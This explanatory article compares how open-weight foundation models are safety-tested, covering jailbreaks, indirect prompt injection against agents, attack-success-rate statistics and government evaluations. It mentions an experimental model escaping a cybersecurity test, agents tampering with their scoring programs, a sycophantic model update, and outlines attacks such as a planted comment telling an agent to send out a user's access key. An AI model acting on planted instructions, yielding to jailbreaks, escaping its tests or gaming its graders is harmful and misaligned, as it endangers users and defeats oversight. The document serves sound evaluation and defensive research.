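# Comparing the safety and robustness of open-weight foundation models: why they differ and how to test them fairly

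## Open-weight models and how their safety is tested

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding assistants, have billions or trillions of weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, but once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the developer knowing.

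Most developers train their models to decline harmful requests and behave as intended, which researchers call safety alignment. Robustness is how well that behaviour holds when someone tries to defeat it. Open-weight models differ widely in both, and published tests often disagree about which model is best, so it helps to know what a test does before interpreting its score.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, first among open-weight models on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo first among American ones. They scored 337 and 323 on an index of general capability, against 368 for the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The index does not measure safety. Other families often included in safety tests are Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Zhipu's GLM, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Mistral's models and OpenAI's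 gpt-oss. Chinese models are the most widely used. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), eight of the ten models that handled the most text on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight.

### What a developer releases

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a fairly typical release, which consists mainly of the models' weights. The larger model's weights take up about 61 gigabytes and fit on a single data-centre chip. The smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

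The weights come with a chat template, the format that marks where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. The model learned to converse in that format, and OpenAI warns that its gpt-oss models need it to perform at their best. The gpt-oss format also ranks authors. OpenAI trained the models to put the system message first when instructions conflict, then the application's developer, then the user, and last the output of tools such as a web browser.

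A model's licence sets the legal terms for using it. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0, which lets people use, modify and sell the model, and added a usage policy. Other developers attach more conditions. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) notes that businesses selling access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million, and that Llama comes with an acceptable-use policy. Courts have not yet tested many of these terms.

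Finally, a model card is a document in which the developer describes a model's training and reports test results. OpenAI chose this term over "system card" for its open-weight models, on the grounds that other people will build the models into their own systems and decide how to keep those systems safe.

People often call all such models "open source". Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, calls the phrase an imprecise shorthand because the developers seldom publish their training data or code. Lambert reserves it for releases that include both, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 and EleutherAI's Pythia. Few releases meet that standard. Mozilla examined sixteen notable ones and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Without the training data, an outside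 safety tester can measure how often gpt-oss refuses a request but cannot look up the examples used to train it to refuse.

Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's app or programming interface. Because their requests and the model's answers pass through the developer's servers, the developer can run guardrails, which are filters or monitors placed around a model and separate from its weights. One guardrail might scan incoming requests for signs of weapons work, and another might block an answer before the user sees it.

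### Why published weights change the safety problem

Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to use any guardrails. A developer can publish a good filter alongside the model, but a user who controls the model can trivially switch it off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Users can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, and thousands of text models altered this way are already in circulation. The developer cannot monitor misuse centrally because it generally does not see the conversations, and it has no accounts to suspend.

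The developer cannot take a release back either. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If the same fault had turned up in the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected model but could not have withdrawn the copies already on other people's machines.

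The risk from removable safeguards depends on who the users are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many people have neither the skill nor the motive to remove them, and is mainly concerned about highly motivated malicious actors. It adds that attackers may also be able to study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed ones.

Open-weight models also have benefits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists wider distribution of power, fewer single points of failure and easier safety research. Hall gives an example from the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face, the platform where most developers share open-weight models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious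 code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

A test of downloaded weights usually measures the bare model, while a test of a closed model usually also measures any guardrails its developer runs. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) compared 34 models and found the closed ones generally more secure, but gave this difference in what is tested as a caveat. An open-weight model may be safer than its bare score suggests if a company puts it behind good filters, and will be far less safe if a criminal retrains it.

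### Safety and security

Testers look for two kinds of failure, and it is easiest to tell them apart by asking who the attacker is.

In a safety test, the attacker is the user. The user asks for something harmful, such as a convincing fraudulent email, and the tester checks whether the model refuses. If a plain request fails, the user may try a jailbreak, an input designed to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. One well-known jailbreak presents the request as part of a novel.

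In a security test the user is the victim. Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent, a model that can run commands and edit files, to repair a program. Someone else has left a comment in one of the files telling the agent to send the engineer's private access key to an outside address. This is an indirect prompt injection: a third party plants instructions in material that a model reads, hoping to redirect what it does. The model passes if it repairs the program and leaves the key alone. (Bazinska and colleagues use "security" more broadly, for any way an adversary can exploit an agent in the setting where it is deployed, which takes in some attacks typed directly by the user.)

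A model can do well at refusing harmful requests and badly at resisting planted instructions, or the reverse, because the two require different abilities. Refusal training teaches a model to recognise harmful content in a user's request, but a planted instruction may contain nothing harmful. Uploading a file or installing a software package is ordinary work for an agent, and it is an attack when the instruction comes from someone with no right to give it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes the weakness as "instruction-boundary confusion", a failure to tell information from commands, which language models receive as one stream of text. Bazinska and colleagues argue that this is hard to patch because the ability to follow instructions in ordinary language also makes the models useful.

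A model can also resist injected commands but comply with dangerous requests. A model that strictly follows the ranking in the gpt-oss format would ignore a command buried in a web page, because tool output ranks last. But following the ranking would not make it refuse a user's dangerous request, so refusal has to be trained separately.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that refusal plays little part in resisting planted instructions. They ran 19 models as agents on 40 realistic computing tasks, with malicious instructions hidden in places such as files and terminal output. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs, yet the share of successful attacks ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. Part of this difference may come from the number of steps models take. Attacks tended to succeed more often against models that took more steps on the clean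 version of the tasks, perhaps because those models came across more planted text. Filters built for chat safety did not help much. On a subset of cases where attacks often worked, the success rate was still about 44% with such filters in place, whereas adding defensive instructions to the agent's prompt reduced it from 58.2% to 14.3%.

### One test from start to finish

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and most published comparisons automate it. An invented example shows the steps.

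Suppose a tester wants to know how easily a certain model will help with fraud and other crimes. She starts with 200 harmful requests, such as one for a message that tricks pensioners into giving up their bank details. The model refuses nearly all of them when she asks directly, so she applies an attack, in this case a fixed method of rewriting each request as a scene in a story. She sends each rewritten request once and saves the 200 responses.

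Next, a judge, either a person or a model, reads the responses and decides which ones count as successful attacks. The judge needs a written rule, and the rule here requires a response to contain material a criminal could use. An outright refusal fails, and so does a story in which the villain writes a clever email that the reader never sees. The judge marks 30 responses as successes.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals for which the judge decided that the attack worked:

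ASR = successful goals ÷ goals attempted = 30 ÷ 200 = 15%

A lower rate is better for the model. The 15% applies only to this set of requests, this attack, one attempt per request and this judge. If the tester retries the 170 failed requests and 12 of them now work, the rate rises to 42 out of 200, or 21%, though the model hasn't changed. If a stricter judge rejects 6 of the original 30 successes, the rate falls to 12%. The 15% also isn't the chance that a determined criminal will succeed or fail, because he can keep trying and change his method.

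Real tests follow the same loop but are more elaborate. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a study from the technology company Cisco, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent 1,024 single-message attacks to each of eight open-weight models. They then ran longer conversations in which an attacking model adjusted its approach after each reply, working from 96 harmful aims and five general strategies. A model failed if it produced harmful content, revealed private information such as its hidden instructions, or otherwise bypassed its restrictions. It passed if it refused or steered the request somewhere harmless. In the conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, served as both attacker and judge. Chang and colleagues present this as a way to keep the scoring objective and consistent. However, a consistent judge also repeats its mistakes, and they acknowledge that their results may include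 false positives and negatives.

To test indirect prompt injection, the tester replaces the harmful request with a harmless task and a planted instruction, and the judge looks at what the agent did. Nguyen and colleagues ran their tasks with and without the planted text to separate the effect of the attack from ordinary mistakes. They counted an attack as successful only if the instruction influenced the agent's actions or decisions, not if the agent merely noticed or quoted it. They also scored the attacks twice, and the method of judging alone changed the average success rate from 19.6% with a model as judge to 15.4% with automatic checks for traces of the attack, such as altered files or suspicious network requests.

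### Who uses the comparisons

Companies use these tests to choose a model to build on. Cisco advises them to find out what a developer prioritised before adopting its model, though Cisco also sells the testing and protection that its study recommends. Still, the demand seems real. In a developer survey that Mozilla published, 26% of 1,411 respondents named security, privacy or compliance among their main difficulties with open models, and 18% named evaluating or comparing them.

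Developers test their own models before release, while they can still change the weights. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss has sections on jailbreaks and on whether the models follow the instruction hierarchy.

Governments have also begun testing models before their weights are released. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published their joint evaluation on 23 July. They focused on what the model could do in a cyberattack rather than how often it refused, which was sensible because anyone with the weights would be able to train the refusals away.

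## What published comparisons found, and where they disagree

Published comparisons agree that open-weight models differ greatly in how well they resist attacks, and most find that open models do worse than closed ones. They agree much less about how individual models rank. For example, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models look very safe in some studies and rather poor in others.

### One message or a whole conversation

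In the Cisco study, Chang and colleagues tested their eight models as black boxes, without knowing what safeguards, if any, were in place. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in one message (single-turn) and over a conversation (multi-turn).

| Model | Developer | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | Google | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 6.35% | 39.66% |
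| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | Meta | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Average | | 13.11% | 64.21% |

Every model did worse in conversation. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as two- to tenfold, but their figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4.

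The models also rank differently in the two columns. Gemma comes fifth on single messages and first on conversations. Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b tie for the best result on single messages, but attacks succeeded in more than half of Phi-4's conversations and about 40% of gpt-oss-20b's.

Within the conversations, the attack strategy made less difference than the model. The five strategies included gradual escalation, role-play and splitting a request into innocent-looking parts. Attack success rates varied by 4 to 15 percentage points across strategies for any one model, and by 57 to 73 points across models for any one strategy. Gemma had the lowest rate under all five strategies, gpt-oss-20b the second lowest and Mistral Large-2 the highest. This consistency gives some support to the ranking, but every result depends on GPT-3.5 Turbo as both attacker and judge.

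Gemma's first place needs some care. With one billion parameters it is a very small model, and it may sometimes have failed to produce anything harmful enough to count. It was not robust across the board either. Against attacks that manipulate the context of a request, its failure rate was 33.7%, close to Mistral Large-2's 35.8%, while gpt-oss-20b's was 5.1%. (Chang and colleagues mostly put the differences between models down to their developers' priorities.)

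The number of conversations behind each percentage is also unclear. Chang and colleagues report 499 "across all models", which would be about 62 for each. But the 96 aims and five strategies make 480 combinations for a single model, so 499 may be the number per model. The gap between gpt-oss-20b and Phi-4 could be chance if each model had 62 conversations, but almost certainly isn't if each had 499. Nobody outside Cisco can settle this by repeating the single-turn part exactly, since the prompts came from Cisco's private database.

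### Open models against closed ones

All eight models Cisco tested were open-weight, so its study cannot show whether closed models would have done better. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) compared both kinds, testing 24 models on 904 scenarios in six areas: safety, honesty, not manipulating users, robustness, accepting human correction, and not working covertly against the people in charge.

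The scenarios pressure a model to behave badly. In one, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience at a startup accelerator, and the model passes if it stands by its criticism. In many scenarios, the testers send follow-up messages only if the model has begun to give way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass.

Overall scores ranged from 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 2.92 for Mistral Large 3. Petrova and Burden classed all nine of the lowest-scoring models as open. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open models 3.41, but these averages match their table of scores only if gpt-oss-120b counts as closed. Counting it as open changes the averages only slightly, to 4.07 and 3.44.

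Open and closed models' scores overlap considerably, despite the gap between their averages. Four open-weight models (gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B) scored between 3.77 and 3.82, ahead of GPT-4o at 3.69 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 3.66. Much of the gap comes from five Anthropic and OpenAI models that scored 4.28 or higher, without which the closed average would be about 3.73. The full gap matters to someone choosing between an open model and the best closed one, but it does not mean that a typical closed model is much safer than a good open one.

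Claude judged the test and Claude models took the top two places, but Petrova and Burden checked for favouritism and found a negligible effect. They also had people rate 50 of the conversations, and the average human ratings correlated with the judge's scores at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But the people and the judge often gave different reasons for similar scores, especially when a model had done something wrong.

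Only 75 of the 904 scenarios belong to the robustness category, which includes jailbreaks, so most are not attacks of the kind Cisco used. Robustness was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. Scores for refusing harmful content averaged 4.65, too high to leave much room for differences between models. Scores for protecting people's privacy varied far more, from 1.22 to 5.00.

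Petrova and Burden also found that models which did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. A single common factor accounted for about 60% of the variation and correlated at 0.72 with an index of general capability. They are cautious about this finding because they measured 37 behaviours on only 24 models. In Cisco's tests, however, lengthening the attacks was enough to change the models' ranking, which would not be expected if safety were one general quality.

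*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a LessWrong post, reports that open-weight and proprietary models are similarly safe overall, and that open models score notably lower only on biological risks. The choice of models could explain part of the disagreement with Petrova and Burden, because the five strongest closed models raise their average considerably.

Newer results suggest the opposite. On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests with reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks. The company keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, even by accident. Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models fared worst.

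Gray Swan also runs contests in which members of the public attack models without knowing which ones they are attacking. In the contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break. Nvidia generally publishes the weights of its Nemotron models. Attackers succeeded in 11.4% of attempts against it, compared with 0.3% against the hardest model to break, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. These rates look low beside Cisco's because Gray Swan reports the success rate per attempt, while Cisco gave the attacker several messages in each conversation in which to succeed once.

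The tracker's results for closed models vary widely too. In its test of jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. The range is far wider for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, both closed models. The reward-hacking test involves no attacker, so it measures a different kind of safety from the contest.

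### Agents with tools

An agent can do damage through its actions as well as its words. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail, Slack and PayPal. Its 6,682 tasks cover 14 fields, such as finance, travel and medicine.

They built the attacks in three steps:

1. They wrote a malicious goal, such as moving money without permission, and a program to check whether it had happened.
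2. An automated attacker made up to ten attempts to achieve the goal against a stand-in agent, for example one running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. It revised its method after each failure.
3. They kept a selection of the attacks that worked and replayed them unchanged against eight other agents.

In 1,998 tasks the attacks are indirect, with instructions planted in an email, a tool description or something else the agent reads. In another 1,878 the user is the attacker. The remaining 2,806 contain no attack and measure whether the agent can do useful work. The checking program inspects the simulated service afterwards. If the goal was to steal money, for example, it checks whether the money left the account.

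The results depend on both the model and its framework, the software that connects it to its tools and runs it step by step.

| Framework | Model | Indirect attacks succeeded | Direct attacks succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | gpt-oss-120b (open) | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
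| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open) | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that agents built on open models are more susceptible to direct misuse. The OpenClaw rows support this, since attacks succeeded much more often with DeepSeek-V4-Pro than with either closed model in the same framework. In the OpenAI rows, however, attacks succeeded less often with gpt-oss-120b than with either closed model. Its poor performance on ordinary tasks suggests that it may simply have been unable to complete some of the attacks. The table includes only two open models, so the general conclusion seems premature.

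The framework mattered about as much as the model. When Chen and colleagues moved GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 58.8% to 38.6%, although the weights were the same. They think running one tool at a time may help. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks tend to run tools in batches, and their agents often carried out a harmful action and refused afterwards.

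The high success rates come from attacks selected because they had already beaten another agent, so they do not show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. When Chen and colleagues stated the malicious goals plainly, almost all the agents refused and the success rate was close to zero. The selected attacks may also work somewhat better against models that resemble the stand-in. Attacks tuned to DeepSeek or Claude might well produce different results.

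### Government tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has evaluated a series of Chinese open-weight models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Some of its later reports focused on capability. Its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking found that the model was the most capable Chinese model at its release. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI also found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

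Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's most detailed recent account of safeguards, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), calls the model's performance mixed.

GLM-5.2 did well against agent hijacking, CAISI's term for indirect prompt injection. CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks separately for each model and each type of task, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of these attacks than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

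Its refusals were much less consistent. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when CAISI added the best of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws. On sensitive biological questions, it answered less often than other Chinese models and much more often than American ones.

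The American models had an advantage in the safeguard tests because CAISI left their developers' guardrails on and ran the Chinese models with none added. This makes it impossible to tell from the results how much of the difference comes from the models' weights. CAISI treats the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it used only prompts in its tests.

The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 more compliant than CAISI did. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI reported that the model refused none of the offensive-cyber tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. The two evaluations of GLM-5.2 may disagree less than they seem to. CAISI also found no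 refusals on exploit development. The cybersecurity refusals it did find came from requests that explicitly stated a malicious purpose, and an evaluator who left out that purpose could easily have seen none.

The next two models in the series were stronger at cyberattacks. In the joint evaluation by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits or other offensive operations.

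The newest model evaluation NIST lists is of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also ran their own tests. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so independent confirmation would be welcome, but the result fits CAISI's and SaferAI's findings that Chinese open-weight models often help with offensive cyber work.

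### The gpt-oss models across the tests

A model's apparent safety can depend greatly on the test, as it does for OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Li and colleagues ranked gpt-oss-20b the safest of 32 open models. The two gpt-oss models did as follows in the three studies above.

| Study | Model | Result | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, single-turn | gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% of attacks succeeded | Tied for best of 8 |
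| Chang and colleagues, multi-turn | gpt-oss-20b | 39.66% succeeded | 2nd of 8 |
| Petrova and Burden | gpt-oss-120b | 3.82 out of 5 | 7th of 24 |
| Chen and colleagues, indirect | gpt-oss-120b | 28.5% succeeded | 3rd of 8 |
| Chen and colleagues, direct | gpt-oss-120b | 46.5% succeeded | 4th of 8 |

OpenAI's own jailbreak test results are fairly close to Cisco's single-turn figure. Chang and colleagues note that OpenAI reported refusal rates of 96.0% to 98.2% for gpt-oss-20b, or failure rates of roughly 2% to 4%.

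The most alarming figure for gpt-oss-120b is the 70% success rate of direct attacks on agents that manage files, one of the 14 domains Chen and colleagues tested. In the same domain and framework, direct attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, at about 84% for each. The rate for gpt-oss-120b in web browsing was 10%.

Several things differed between the studies:

- They did not test the same model. Cisco and Li and colleagues used the 20-billion-parameter version, and the other two studies used the larger one. Chang and colleagues list a comparison of the two as future work.
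- The models had different rivals. Cisco compared gpt-oss-20b only with other open models. Six closed models finished ahead of gpt-oss-120b in Petrova and Burden's ranking, but no open one did. It was also almost level with the models just below it, scoring 3.82 to Kimi K2's 3.81 and DeepSeek V3.2's 3.80.
- Cisco's attacker adapted to each model's replies. Chen and colleagues replayed fixed attacks that had worked on another agent, and most of Petrova and Burden's scenarios did not try to defeat the model's safeguards at all.
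- Cisco tested conversation alone, while Chen and colleagues gave the models working tools. Petrova and Burden simulated tools in some of their scenarios.
- GPT-3.5 Turbo judged Cisco's conversations and Claude Opus 4.5 judged Petrova and Burden's. Chen and colleagues used programs that checked whether the harm had actually occurred.

The last difference probably helped gpt-oss-120b. A judge reading a conversation can mark a model down as soon as it agrees to help, but a program that checks the outcome records a failed attack if the model agrees and then fails to carry out the task. Chen and colleagues say that gpt-oss-120b complied with most attacks but often could not complete them. In customer-relationship software, it finished only 4.2% of its ordinary tasks, and indirect attacks succeeded 9.3% of the time. In the same framework and field, GPT-5.2 finished 72.7% of ordinary tasks, and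 those attacks succeeded 66.4% of the time.

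## Stating the claim, the attacker and the attack budget

A tester who claims that one model is safer than another has to say what quantity is lower for the safer one. In Cisco's study, Phi-4 did much better on single messages than in conversations. These results measure different things, and someone who calls Phi-4 "safe" could mean either.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework for making the choice explicit, starting with an analogy from medicine. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the old one. Doctors want to know about future patients, so they use the 65% to estimate the survival rate in a wider population. That wider rate is the estimand, the exact quantity the measured number is meant to estimate. Competent researchers would not compare two-year survival on one treatment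 with three-year survival on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often contain this kind of mismatch.

### The threat model and the estimand

A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. Chouldechova and colleagues build theirs from three parts:

- success criteria, which define the responses that count as harmful
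- a distribution of goals, meaning the range of harmful requests the tester cares about and how common each kind is
- conditions, such as the attacker's knowledge, tools and access to the model.

Together with a rule for counting attempts, these parts fix the estimand. If the attacker gets one attempt per request, it is

α = Pr[s(R, P) = 1]

Here P is a request drawn at random from the distribution of goals, and R is the model's response after the attacker applies their method to P. The function s equals 1 if the response meets the success criteria and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate estimates α from a limited list of requests and the verdicts of an imperfect judge.

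A sound comparison needs both conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands are comparable and that the difference between them is relevant to the claim. Measurement validity means that each success rate accurately measures its estimand. A measurement can be invalid because the list of requests misrepresents the goals, for example, or because the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on the other. Testing more requests narrows the margin of error but fixes neither problem. A precise definition isn't enough either. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a tester could precisely define a harmful response as one containing the word "hibiscus", which has nothing to do with safety.

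The tester from the fraud example could now replace "Model A is safer than Model B" with a fuller claim. Suppose an attacker can send messages but cannot alter the weights. He asks for help with common kinds of fraud, rewrites each request as a story and tries once. The claim is that he gets usable material less often from Model A than from Model B. This claim is much narrower, but a test can support or refute it.

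The conditions need more care with open-weight models because the attacker may have the weights. Most tests only let the attacker send prompts. An attacker with the weights can also calculate which changes to a prompt make the model more likely to comply, or retrain the model. Chouldechova and colleagues designed their framework for attacks made through prompts and note that attacks that use the weights need a different set-up. They also exempt red teaming that looks for examples of jailbreaks rather than success rates, since one working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists.

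### One attempt against the best of 392

Their main example comes from a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The first, GCG, appends a string of characters to the request and uses the model's weights to improve the string step by step. Huang and colleagues ran it for 500 steps and took one response to the final string. The second attack, which they devised, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They collected eight responses at each of 49 settings and used a scoring model to choose the most promising of the 392. Their attack succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%.

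The 31% estimates how often a single response succeeds, while the 89% estimates how often at least one of 392 does. If each attempt has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A request with a 1% chance per attempt therefore has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of working at least once in 392 attempts. The new attack may still be better, but these figures don't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the intermediate strings it produced.

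To see how much of the advantage came from counting, they reran the new attack on two Llama 2 models, with 49 responses per request at every setting. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly all settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as the settings became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is enough for an attacker with 49 tries.

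Repetition alone can rival elaborate jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a very random setting, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In the study that supplied the requests, a single try succeeded on 31%, and the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% with about 50 tries. (The judges differed, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable.)

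Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at the default settings of Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. When they sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 harmful requests once, none succeeded. When they sent each request 100 times, a judge model found at least one success for half of the requests. They also read the responses informally themselves and put the figure at about 42%.

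An attack success rate also depends on its denominator. In late 2025 Gray Swan ran a public contest in which 464 people used planted instructions to try to hijack agents built on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) with Opus and in all 37 with Gemini. The rate per attempt is useful for estimating how many attacks will get through, and the rate per scenario for estimating what a crowd could eventually break after thousands of attempts.

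A tester who tries several attacks must also state the rule for combining their results. Suppose ten attacks each work on a different tenth of the requests. The success rate is 100% if a request counts as a success when any attack works on it, and 10% if the tester reports only the single best attack. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, researchers have used the name "Top-1" for both rules.

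Some testers count a jailbreak as successful only if it keeps working when they repeat it. *The Great Pretender* (2026) notes that going from one evaluation to ten can sharply lower the measured success rate of an unchanged attack, because the stricter rule filters out prompts that worked once by luck.

### When more attempts reverse the ranking

The number of attempts per request can also determine which model looks safer. Suppose Model C always complies with 10% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while Model D has a 5% chance of complying with any harmful request each time it is sent.

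| Attempts per request | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 10% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 10% | 92% |

D looks twice as safe as C after one attempt, but it falls behind at the third and has failed on almost every request by the 50th. A company worried about casual misuse might reasonably choose D. One that expects persistent attackers should choose C, unless the 10% of requests that C always answers are the most dangerous.

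The models diverge because their chances of failure are spread differently across requests. The success rate after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all requests, so it depends on the whole range of values of p. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe that range with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities. For large numbers of attempts N, they derive the approximation

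success rate after N attempts ≈ 1 − c × N^(−a)

The constants c and a are specific to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests. Each time N doubles, the share of requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded shrinks by the same factor. If a is 0.4, each doubling reduces that share by about a quarter.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The obvious alternative, treating each request's observed success frequency as its true chance of success, had an average error of 12 points because it assigns zero chance to any request for which all 100 attempts failed.

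They also found a real reversal, but between attacks rather than models. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering the letters of a request succeeded less often than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the success rate was about 93% for random alteration and about 75% for the attack model.

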